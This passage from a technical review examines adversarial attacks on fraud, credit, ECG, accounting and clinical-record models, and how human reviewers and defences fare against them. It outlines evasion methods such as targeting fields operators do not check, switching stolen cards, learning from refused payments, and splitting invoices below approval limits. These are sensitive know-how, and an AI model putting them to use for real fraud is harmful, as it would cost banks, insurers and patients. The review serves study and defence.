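Measurements like these are rare. *PixSim* (2026) describes a simulator of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system that includes a queue of analysts. It assumes a median review time of six minutes, several times longer than the retailer's analysts took, because there was no public source for the figure. It also assumes that analysts refuse 85% of flagged fraudulent payments from hijacked accounts, but only 55% of those in which a scammer talked the victim into paying.

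A clinician who receives an electrocardiogram gets the heart's voltage curve, the patient's details, the time, some measurements and the machine's own diagnosis, according to *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram*. The person who is supposed to check the software's answer therefore sees it alongside the recording. Many recordings don't get even that check. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) expected tens of millions of Americans to be wearing devices that record heart traces by the end of that year, and thought it impractical for clinicians to read all the traces.

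Security analysts are further removed from the model's input data. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites large companies whose systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Detection software turns a tiny fraction of these into alerts, and other software filters, ranks and combines the alerts before anyone reads them. According to *SAIBERSOC* (2020), first-tier analysts then pick out the alerts that look like real threats, and more experienced second-tier analysts investigate them. *Sonification in security operations centres* (2018) reports that analysts' screens show the output of security tools and sometimes unprocessed network packets. An analyst may therefore never see the row of counts and averages that the attacker had to alter.

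Estimates of the workload vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and close to 1,000 for the largest, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. First-tier analysts spend about ten minutes on an alert that needs a person, according to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), and *SherAgent* (2026) reports 10 to 20 minutes for a serious one. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) estimates that sorting alerts takes up half of an analyst's shift. Half of an eight-hour shift is enough for 12 to 24 alerts at 10 to 20 minutes each, so 100 alerts a day would occupy roughly four to eight analysts. In interviews for *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018), analysts said they had too many alerts and too little time, and doubted that the alerts were accurate. An analyst with such doubts may well blame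 a strange record on faulty software.

### An attack that avoids the fields experts watch

LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues published in 2019, starts from the idea that reviewers don't look at every field equally closely. For a loan application, an expert will probably check the income thoroughly and pay little attention to the number of pets. The attack therefore gives each feature $i$ a weight $v_i$ for how closely an expert watches it, and measures how perceptible a perturbation $\delta$ is by its weighted length $\|v \odot \delta\|$, where $\odot$ multiplies each change by the weight of its feature. (Ballet and colleagues square this length in their definition but not in the attack.)

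Suppose income has a weight of 0.98 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.20, with both features on a common scale. An applicant could get the loan by raising either income by 0.5 or the number of pets by 1.0. The weighted lengths of these changes are 0.49 and 0.20, so the attack changes the number of pets, although that change is twice as long before weighting.

The attack looks for a perturbation that makes the following sum small:

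$$g(\delta) = \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, t) + \lambda\,\|v \odot \delta\|_2.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large while the model is far from giving the answer $t$ that the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. The search works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Calculate the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\delta$, and move $\delta$ a small step in the opposite direction.
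3. Add $\delta$ to the original row, and pull every feature back into the range between its smallest and largest values in the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Of all the rows along the way that changed the model's answer, return the one with the smallest weighted length.

The weights are supposed to represent an expert's attention, but Ballet and colleagues set them without asking any experts. They used the absolute correlation between each feature and the outcome, scaled so that the vector $v$ has length 1. They chose this definition for its simplicity and said others were possible. Correlation is a rough guide to what people check, since an auditor may check a field that predicts little because applicants often lie about it, and may skip a field that predicts a lot because the bank already has the true value.

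The experiments used four sets of credit data, a neural network for each, and 250 test records per set. Ballet and colleagues dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. They compared LowProFool with DeepFool, which minimises the ordinary length of the perturbation:

| Data | LowProFool: success | DeepFool: success | LowProFool: weighted length | DeepFool: weighted length |
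|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Credit card defaults | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club loans | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's by the ordinary measure, but shorter by the weighted one. On three of the four datasets, they were also much shorter than the weighted distance from the original record to its nearest neighbour, but on the Australian data they were about four times that distance. FGSM succeeded on 59% of the credit card records, 19% of the German records and none of the records in the other datasets.

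The comparison scores perceptibility with the same quantity that LowProFool minimises and DeepFool ignores, so it shows that the search works as designed but can't show that a lender would miss the changes. One reason to doubt that people would miss them is the diabetes record in which LowProFool more than doubled the glucose value, because a doctor checking for diabetes would probably look at glucose first.

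LowProFool has performed poorly in later tests, even as an attack. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran it against five neural networks on phishing, loan and botnet data, and counted only altered records that obeyed every feasibility constraint. It lowered accuracy in one of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, from 69.5% to 69.2%. Their own attack, which takes the constraints into account, reduced the five networks' accuracy on loan data from between 66% and 70% to between 0.2% and 55.5%, but it also had no effect on the botnet data. Other algorithms can still avoid closely watched fields, though, and researchers at Sony later built analysts' checks into an attack on a fraud model.

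Simonetto and colleagues accept that altered records need to look right where people check them by hand. But they note that nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility, including LowProFool's weights and Kireev and colleagues' costs, with human judgements.

### Two experiments with heart traces

The closest substitute for such a comparison comes from electrocardiograms. Clinicians read these by eye as shapes, so the results may not carry over to tables of lab values.

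Han and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, attacked a neural network that sorts short recordings from a single lead into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The data were 8,528 public recordings, of which the researchers kept a tenth for testing. Ordinary PGD adds small square steps to the curve, which no heart produces. Han and colleagues therefore smoothed the perturbation during the attack:

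$$\delta = \frac{K_1 * \theta + K_2 * \theta + \cdots + K_5 * \theta}{5}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the raw perturbation, and each $K_j * \theta$ replaces every point in $\theta$ with a weighted average of the points around it. The five averages cover between 5 and 19 points. The attack adjusts $\theta$ with PGD, so it searches directly for a smooth change that fools the network. The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

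Two specialist clinicians, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical activity, first judged whether each original trace and its altered version belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs, even though the alterations had changed the network's answer.

The clinicians' second task was to tell real traces from altered ones. Given 100 pairs with ordinary PGD alterations, they picked out the altered trace 95% of the time on average. With the smoothed alterations, they averaged 62% (guessing would give 50%). One clinician got 59%, which could be luck, but the heart specialist got 65%, and someone guessing on 100 pairs would do that well only about once in 500 tries. Han and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the smoothed traces indistinguishable from real ones.

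Pairs also make the task easier than it is in a clinic, where readers have no second trace to compare and no warning that anything is wrong. A common model of such choices gives a rough estimate of the difference. It assumes that a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve for real traces and another of the same width, shifted upwards, for altered ones. Under this model, readers who pick the altered trace in 62% of pairs would detect only about 3% of altered traces shown singly, if they wrongly flagged 1% of real ones. For the crude alterations, which readers picked in 95% of pairs, they would detect 50% at the same false alarm rate.

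In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) used the same public recordings and showed single traces to three cardiologists. They took 12 originals, made three altered versions of each, and shuffled all 48. One attack minimised the $L_2$ distance, another minimised a smoothness measure (the variance of the differences between consecutive points of the perturbation), and the third minimised both. All three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. The only error was on an unaltered trace, when one cardiologist mistook atrial fibrillation for another rhythm.

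The cardiologists apparently noticed some of the alterations but attributed them to instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses stayed correct because cardiologists rely on the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys. An attacker may therefore not need to hide a change if the reviewer has an innocent explanation for it.

The type of alteration did not affect the diagnoses, but it did affect how close to the original a trace looked. Chen and colleagues also showed 57 people without medical training an original trace and two altered versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. In 81% of comparisons, they chose the version that minimised the smoothness measure over the $L_2$ one. The $L_2$ versions had rows of small peaks that are almost impossible in a heartbeat, yet the cardiologists diagnosed those traces correctly too. A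 correct diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that a reader missed the alteration. The cardiologists were asked to name the rhythm, not to look for tampering.

Sometimes a patient's earlier heart traces are available for comparison. Chen and colleagues note that heart traces are almost as individual as fingerprints, so this comparison would expose an attacker who submits someone else's trace. They expect it to miss a small perturbation, which leaves the patient's own pattern largely intact.

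These two experiments involved five clinicians in all, and neither used tabular data. For loan applications, payments, lab results and network records, the claim that reviewers miss adversarial inputs is an assumption. It is reasonable because analysts have little time and already miss many frauds, but He and colleagues' opposite impression is also a reasonable assumption. A fairly simple direct test would be to mix altered records into an ordinary queue, without including the originals or warning the reviewers, and count how many they question. *SAIBERSOC* proposes a similar test for security centres, in which experimenters inject synthetic attacks to measure how well analysts perform.

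### Showing reviewers what the decision depends on

Renard and colleagues propose giving the reviewer a list of the features that the model's decision on a record depends on. The reviewer can then ask the customer for proof of those features. Three of the researchers also worked on LowProFool, which exploits fields that the model relies on and the expert ignores. The list is meant to draw the expert's attention to those fields.

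The method, Local Adversarial Detection (LAD), treats the model as a black box. For each application, it samples 1,000 other points that get the opposite answer and draws a straight line from the application to each of them. It queries the model at 100 points along each line to find where the answer flips, which locates the nearby decision boundary. LAD then generates new points around these places, uses the model to label them, and trains a small decision tree on the labels. The features that matter most in this tree make up the list.

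Renard and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Their two pieces of evidence both come from the German credit data, with a random forest as the model. Close to an application, LAD's small tree agreed with the forest more often than an existing substitute model that imitates the forest everywhere did, but the advantage disappeared as the neighbourhood grew. The other piece of evidence is a single example in which an applicant who is 47 gives their age as 46, and the forest accepts the application. LAD lists the credit amount first, with an importance of 0.43, then the credit history with 0.28 and the age with 0.10.

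Renard and colleagues argue that the expert would check the age first, because it is the first feature on the list that a customer could easily falsify. This takes some judgement, since two other features rank higher and the age is only slightly ahead of housing, at 0.09. LAD also makes a list for every application, honest or not, and raises no alarm. Its detection and false alarm rates can only be measured by testing what reviewers do with the lists, which Renard and colleagues did not do.

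Amarasinghe and colleagues showed their three analysts the six features that had contributed most to the model's score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. They identified these features with three common methods: TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values (how far each feature pushed the score up or down), TreeInterpreter and LIME. They also tested two other conditions, one with random features and one with plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

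| What the analysts saw besides the purchase | Seconds per case | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 51 | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67 | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Score and LIME | 58 | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| Score and random features | 56 | 38.7% | 10.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62 | 29.9% | 9.5% |

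None of the three explanation methods measurably improved the analysts' decisions, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts caught fewer frauds with the explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to tell whether the decline was due to chance. They nevertheless felt more confident, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

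These results count against lists that only give the reviewer more to read on the same screen. LAD's list is meant for deciding what proof to request. In the German example, studying the form for longer would not have exposed the applicant, because 46 is an ordinary age, but a copy of an identity card would have. Requesting proof can't verify a field that has no independent record, such as the stated purpose of a loan.

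## How are fraud and credit models deceived through transaction data?

Fraud models depend heavily on the bank's records of a card's earlier payments, which the bank can compare with a new payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's inputs into raw features, such as the amount and the merchant's country, and aggregated features, which the bank's software calculates from earlier payments with the same card or at the same terminal. A fraudster with a stolen card chooses the amount but normally doesn't know the card's history.

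### One payment, many features

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a card whose payments in the last hour add up to 1,200, including the current payment of 100. If the fraudster lowers the current payment to 50, the sum falls to 1,150. Other features change with it. Suppose the card made eight payments in that hour, and its earlier payments during the week averaged 120 with a standard deviation of 40:

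| Feature | Payment of 100 | Payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the last hour | 1,200 | 1,150 |
| Average payment in the last hour | 150 | 143.75 |
| This payment divided by that average | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviations from the week's average | −0.5 | −1.75 |

Waiting has a larger effect than lowering the amount. Once the other seven payments are more than an hour old, the sum is only 100. Switching to another card has the largest effect, because every feature the bank calculates per card resets, including the count of payments, which goes back to 1.

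An attack that directly edits the features calculated from transactions may produce values that nobody could create by making real transactions. Melo and colleagues consider a card with 5 payments in the last 24 hours. An algorithm can change that count to 12, but a fraudster would have to move 7 other payments into the 24-hour period, and each would change other sums and counts. Attackers trying to evade network detectors have the same problem.

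### Sony's attack on a system in use

In 2021, researchers at Sony adapted three image attacks to fraud data and then tried their method on a deployed system. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, first had to deal with the rarity of fraud. A model trained mostly on honest records gives nearly everything a low score, so its owner sets the threshold $t$ far below 0.5. The attacks in a widely used software library stopped as soon as the score fell below 0.5, when the model was still rejecting the record. Cartella and colleagues gave the attacks the real threshold. For one of them, ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying the model, they also replaced the loss with

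$$f(x') = \max(h(x') - t,\ 0),$$

which reaches zero only when the model accepts the record. They rounded altered values to permitted ones and locked the fields that an applicant can't edit.

They also changed how all three attacks, Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO, measure distance. LowProFool had assumed that reviewers watch the fields that predict the outcome. Cartella and colleagues treat these as separate matters. They set $c_i = 1$ if operators check field $i$ and 0 if they don't, and let $v_i$ be the field's importance to the model. Each change then counts with the weight

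$$w_i = \alpha c_i + \beta\,[(1-c_i)(1-v_i) + c_i v_i].$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, an unchecked field of importance 0.9 has a weight of 0.05, and a checked field of the same importance has a weight of 0.95. The attack therefore targets important fields that no operator checks. Unchecked fields of low importance have a weight of 0.45, since changing them would achieve little.

The published experiment used the German credit data, with the 300 rejected applications in the role of frauds. The target was an XGBoost model with a threshold of 0.192, which correctly rejected 82 applications in the test set. The unmodified attacks got none of the 82 accepted. With the right threshold, all three attacks got all of them accepted, though up to 87% of the values they produced were impossible. The success rate stayed at 100% after Cartella and colleagues had ruled out impossible values and locked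 four fields, including age and credit history. They counted how many checked fields each attack changed across the 82 applications:

| Attack | Valid values only | With the new weights | With locked fields as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

With the weights, the Boundary attack changed fewer than three checked fields per application, down from about seven. The choice of algorithm mattered more, because ZOO without the weights changed fewer checked fields than Boundary did with them. Cartella and colleagues assumed which 10 of the 20 fields operators check, so the table can't show whether a real operator would have noticed the changes.

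One application needed only a single change to deceive the model. Changing the applicant's checking account status from code A12 to code A14 lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues call such a change highly imperceptible. In this dataset, however, A12 means a small positive balance and A14 means no checking account, so a bank that holds the account would find the lie by checking its own records.

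Cartella and colleagues used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a real production system, which they don't identify. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without human review.

Much of the gap between 100% and 13.6% comes from differences in what the attacker could do. In the laboratory, the attacker could query the target itself and continue until it accepted the record. The production system received finished records that the researchers had designed against another model. Most of the 35 lower scores were evidently not low enough, and Cartella and colleagues suggest aiming further below the threshold. The two results also come from different data, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of deployment alone.

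The 13.6% rate comes from only 44 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 27%. Cartella and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the training data, which few outsiders would, and they don't report how many transactions would have passed after random edits. Still, one acceptance in about seven attempts may be enough for a fraudster if failed attempts have few consequences.

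### Learning from refused payments

According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), few researchers had attacked fraud detectors at that time. Lunghi and colleagues explain that the main attacks on card fraud detection required malware on the customer's device to read past payments. Stealing a card is much easier than installing that malware. Their attack, FRAUD-RLA, needs neither the customer's payment history nor a training dataset.

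They split a payment into three parts, $x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle$. The fraudster controls $x_c$ (the amount, for example), knows $x_k$ but can't change it, and doesn't know $x_u$, which includes the card's history. Every query is a real attempt at fraud, and a refusal may cost the fraudster the card. The attack therefore has to learn while it steals. It uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error:

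1. A small neural network takes the known features $x_k$ and outputs a probability distribution over the features the fraudster controls.
2. The attack draws values from this distribution and submits the payment.
3. It gets a reward of 1 if the fraud system accepts the payment and 0 if not.
4. It adjusts the network so that rewarded choices become more likely, and goes on to the next payment.

Lunghi and colleagues tested this against a random forest and a neural network. They paired each with a rule that refuses payments with extreme values. For comparison they used mimicry, which copies the statistical pattern of honest payments and so needs a sample of them. On simulated card data, these shares of frauds got through:

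| Fraudster's control over the aggregated features | Model | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Full | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| None, and values unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| None, and values unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The rows without control match the situation that Lunghi and colleagues consider realistic. In those rows, the neural network failed almost completely, while the random forest held up well, missing 28% of the attacks compared with 18% of the ordinary frauds in its test data. The forest would have refused about 2,880 of a fraudster's 4,000 attempts, and the fraudster would presumably have run out of cards long before making that many.

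The random forest did worse on real card payments from 2013, where 64% to 69% of 4,000 frauds got through even though the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features. But the dataset's publisher had replaced nearly all the columns with anonymous mathematical combinations of the originals, which no fraudster can set directly, and Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which columns the attacker controlled. All the datasets also had about as many frauds as legitimate payments, whereas in practice frauds are a tiny share of payments, and the simulated fraud detection system didn't change during the attack.

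### Do alterations carry over to another model?

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used the same 2013 card payments to study transfer attacks. They applied FGSM to frauds that a logistic regression had caught. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%, and 36 of the altered payments passed. They then gave these 36 to a random forest, which accepted 34, a transfer rate the paper reports as 94%.

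The figure is far above Sony's 13.6%, but the two aren't comparable because Fok and colleagues trained both models on data from the same source and tested the second model only on payments that had already deceived the first. The 34 frauds that deceived both models are about 38% of the roughly 90 that the logistic regression had caught.

The alterations were also large. FGSM moved each of the 28 anonymous columns by 2.2. Principal component analysis orders these columns from most to least variable, so a step of 2.2 is a much bigger jump in the last column than in the first. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the fields a fraudster could actually change hardly moved, with the amount going from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time changing by 2.2 seconds. Nobody knows what payment would produce the new values in the 28 anonymous columns, or whether one exists.

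Fok and colleagues report that larger steps didn't push the share of caught frauds below 56%. This is odd because in a linear model like their logistic regression, the score keeps falling as the step grows, so a large enough step should get every fraud accepted. Rounding is a likely cause. When the model's fraud probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the record unchanged. If rounding is the cause, the 56% reflects a fault in the attack, and the model is less robust than it appears.

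### The test protocol can decide the result

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured in *FraudBench* how much such results depend on the rules of the test. They attacked the same neural networks under several sets of rules, with the same limit on the size of each change. One test ignored the feasibility constraints during the attack and threw out invalid records afterwards. Another repaired the record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating the loan instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. A third did the same and also locked the fields that an attacker can't edit. The table gives the number of valid records for which the attack changed the model's answer, averaged over three runs.

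| Data | Invalid records removed afterwards | Repaired at each step | Repaired, with fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who only filtered the results would have concluded that the loan model was practically safe. Simonetto and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 2021 experiments.

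Locking the lender's own fields made the attack on the loan model more successful because every record was then valid. When the attack could edit every field, it changed an implied total of about 2,830 answers, but only 73% of them came from valid records. With the fields locked, it changed 2,832 answers, all from valid records. Access to the lender's fields therefore gained the attacker nothing and only led to records that broke the rules.

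For online payments, locking the fields removed nearly all the danger. Zeng and colleagues infer that the model relied mostly on features the attacker could not control. They also report PR-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks frauds above honest payments when frauds are rare, with 1 as a perfect score. The model's PR-AUC fell from 0.433 without an attack to 0.075 under the attack that ignored all rules, but only to 0.412 under the one with repairs and locked fields.

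The choice of test also changed which model looked best. When a query attack on the online payments ignored the rules, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last. After Zeng and colleagues filtered out the invalid records, the order reversed. The filtered ranking may be a poor measure of robustness, though, because the neural network's filtered score was 0.432, almost the same as its score without an attack. Zeng and colleagues used the most realistic test, the repairing attack, only with gradients. XGBoost doesn't have gradients, so they didn't run this test on the type of model that banks use most.

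The counts call for caution because they include any changed answer, so some of the cases may be good borrowers whom the attack turned into apparent defaulters. Each change is also limited to a fraction of a standard deviation, which doesn't measure what the change would cost or earn a fraudster.

### What an attack costs a lender

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, tried to express the damage in money. An attacker with full access made small changes to credit records, and the AUC of a small neural network fell from 0.735 to 0.658. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random good borrower, so guessing gives 0.5.) For each loan, the expected loss is

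$$\text{EL} = \text{PD} \times \text{LGD} \times \text{EAD},$$

the probability of default times the share of the money lost in a default times the amount owed. Over the whole portfolio it rose from 15,071 to 15,841 units, or about 5%.

The 5% increase measures how far the lender's forecast was off, not money that attackers took. Altering an application doesn't change whether the borrower will repay, so only the model's estimate of PD can have moved. A dishonest applicant wants a lower estimate, which would reduce the calculated loss while raising the real one. Baviskar's attack instead pushed every record towards the wrong answer, and since most borrowers repay, it probably raised more estimates than it lowered. The study is by a single independent researcher, and its formula for the cheapest decision threshold wrongly makes the lender more lenient as missed defaults become more expensive.

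In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) attacked three models trained on Lending Club loans by altering only six fields, including income, the purpose of the loan and the balance on revolving credit. The AUC fell from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. The share of defaulters who get a loan measures the harm more directly than AUC does. After a DeepFool attack, the transformer identified only 51% of defaulters, down from 76%. For logistic regression, the share identified fell from 76% to 56%.

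These results depend on which fields an applicant can falsify. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the attacker change the revolving balance, which lenders can often get from a credit bureau. Zeng and colleagues treat credit-bureau data as fixed.

### Training a model on altered payments

In adversarial training for payments, the calculated features of each altered record have to match its raw ones. Melo and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built this into the training:

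1. Train an ordinary model of boosted decision trees.
2. Take some of the frauds in the training data (5% in the final version) and search for changes to their raw features that lower the model's score, within a cost limit.
3. Carry these changes over to the calculated features.
4. Continue training with the altered frauds included, and repeat until the results under attack stop improving.

The third step is the difficult one. The method can update sums and ratios exactly, as in the example of 1,200 and 1,150. When the attack shifts the time of a payment, an exact update would require searching the whole history again, which is too slow at every round. Instead, the method looks up the feature's average value at the new hour if the merchant is busy, and uses a separate model to estimate the new value if the card has few payments. Melo and colleagues dropped the features that they couldn't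 estimate well, and the fraud model lost no significant accuracy.

The cost of each change comes from interviews with fraud experts, on a scale where all changes together total 100: 3 for disguising the network, 4 for disguising the location, up to 18 for shifting the time, up to 26 for changing the amount, 33 for a new card number, and 49 for a card on which everything is different. Even random search deceived the ordinary model in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the cost limit, and replacing the card was among the most effective changes.

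The test used about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. Without an attack, the ordinary model caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate payments. Under moderate attacks its performance fell by about 30%, a loss that adversarial training largely prevented. Under the most aggressive attacks the ordinary model was no better than guessing, and the trained models remained useful. In return, they performed 4% to 7% worse when nobody attacked. ("Performance" here is the area under the curve of caught frauds against false alarms, up to a false alarm rate of 1%.)

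The test attacks came from the same list of changes used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles other changes. Later results give some reason to doubt that it would handle them well. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training on one gradient attack helped against another but did little against random extreme values. Their transformer trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.980 on FGSM-altered data but only 0.901 on unaltered data.

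A model that performs better under attack than without one has probably learned to recognise the attack. The gradient attacks in this study altered only defaulters' records, as the unchanged results for good borrowers confirm, so any trace of FGSM in a record identified the borrower as a defaulter. Such a model works partly as a detector for one known kind of manipulation, and its high score is little evidence of how well it would handle other kinds.

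In Zeng and colleagues' tests with repaired records and locked fields, adversarial training raised the loan model's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316, about what an ordinary model scores when it isn't under attack. They also tried a simple filter that cuts off values more than three standard deviations from the average. It didn't help on the loans and made the results worse on both payment datasets. Changing a value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely makes it extreme, so the filter has little to remove.

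Another way to deal with replaced cards is to follow the customer's account instead of the card. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the payment company Ant International that reads a user's earlier payments in order. It encodes each card and device as a fixed pattern of bits, so a new card straight after a refusal shows up as a change of pattern. In use, losses from payments that customers later disputed were 37.7% lower than with the previous XGBoost-based system, with both systems intervening in 0.5% of payments. This comparison covers ordinary traffic, not a controlled attack. The model also needs a payment history, which 77% of payments to the small merchants in the study lacked.

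### Accounting entries made to look ordinary

An employee who hides fraud in a company's books has to get past the auditor's software. This software applies fixed rules, such as flagging invoices above an approval limit, and statistical tests for unusual entries. Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, trained a neural network on 307,457 lines from a real company's accounts to generate new entries. The network compresses each entry to a point on a plane, where entries of the same kind, such as supplier invoices, form a cluster. A fraudster can pick a point inside a suitable cluster, and the network turns it into an entry with an ordinary combination of values.

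Schreyer and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an invoice for $47,632.45 exceeds an approval limit of $25,000, so the fraudster replaces it with five smaller entries, the largest for $19,052.98. In the second, a single payment of $8,920 stands out because it went to a rarely used account, so the fraudster leaves that record unchanged and adds 15 similar payments to make the account look busy.

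Neither example shows that the method works, because Schreyer and colleagues didn't run any audit software on the entries and report no detection rate. The five amounts in the first example are exactly 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the original invoice, which looks more like a split chosen by hand than the output of a network. An auditor who adds up the entries with the same supplier and account would recover the original total. The 15 extra payments have a different problem, which is that each needs a matching movement of money. If they resemble the four printed in the paper, they add roughly $124,000 to the account, and an auditor who checked the bank statements would see that the company never paid it.

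## How can patient records be altered to mislead a clinical model?

An auditor can check a suspicious payment against the bank statement, but a hospital seldom has an independent copy of a diagnosis or a blood result. Anyone who doubts an entry has to compare it with the rest of the patient's record or examine the patient again.

### Codes, measurements and gaps

Attacks on clinical models mostly target two parts of the electronic health record (EHR). One is the history of visits, an ordered list in which each visit has an unordered set of diagnosis codes. The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose ninth edition gives lower back pain the number 724.2, for example. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used insurance claims of this kind. In its heart failure data, the average patient had 39 visits with about four codes each, and the data contained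 8,692 different codes. As a table with a row per visit and a column per code, the average record has about 337,000 cells, of which about 160 contain a 1 and the rest a 0. An attacker can only add, remove or swap a code.

The other part is the table of measurements. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, arranged intensive-care data as a grid of 19 measurements by 48 hours. Nurses and monitors record vital signs every hour, but blood results exist only for hours when someone took blood. Sun and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's average for that measurement.

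Filling gaps with the patient's average spreads a false result through the grid, much as an altered payment changes a card's sums and averages. Suppose a patient stays for 48 hours and the laboratory measures potassium twice, at 4.0 and 5.0 mmol/L. The other 46 hours get the average, 4.5. If someone changes the second result to 5.6, the average becomes 4.8, and all 46 filled-in values rise by 0.3.

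### Who would gain from a false record?

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers et al., 2019), a policy article in *Science*, gives the best-known answer. It looks for people whose interests differ from those of the model's owner. American health insurance has many such people. Doctors and hospitals want high payments, while insurers want low ones and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud in claims. Some providers already upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. An attack algorithm could search for the combinations of codes that pay the most without being flagged as fraud.

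Some effective alterations add nothing false to the record. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to refuse that combination. It recommended listing the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an insurer refuses a claim coded as metabolic syndrome but pays the same claim when it has separate codes for high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. The patient has all of these conditions, so checking the claim against the patient wouldn't expose the change.

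Doctors may also alter records to help patients. Insurers use risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor who is certain a patient needs the drug might add codes or phrases that lower the score. Drug and device companies could gain from altering trial data if regulators let an algorithm measure the outcome. A company could, for instance, add noise to readings from patients' wearable devices after treatment. The altered heart traces described earlier suggest this is technically possible.

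Harming a patient is a less likely motive. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). His *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) accepts that the people who supply the data have no reason to deceive the model in many medical applications.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, but that cruder manipulation was extremely common. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a review, describes a patient who came for a tetanus booster but was billed for an office visit, with a record of back pain that she denied having. Falsifying that record did not require an algorithm. An attack designed against an insurer's model might look the same in the files, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence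 that there are none. All the attacks described below were run on stored research data.

Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each result at the moment of measurement and compare it with the hash of whatever later reaches the model. A mismatch would reveal that someone had changed a lab value after it was measured. This wouldn't help against a doctor who enters a misleading code at the start, because the original hash would be computed from that code.

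### Which measurements matter most?

Sun and colleagues attacked a model to find the measurements and hours at which a small error would change a prediction, so that clinicians could take extra care there.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital's intensive-care units between 2001 and 2012. The dataset used had 37,559 patient series, and 11.1% of the patients died in hospital. The target model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. It predicted death with an AUC of 0.909.

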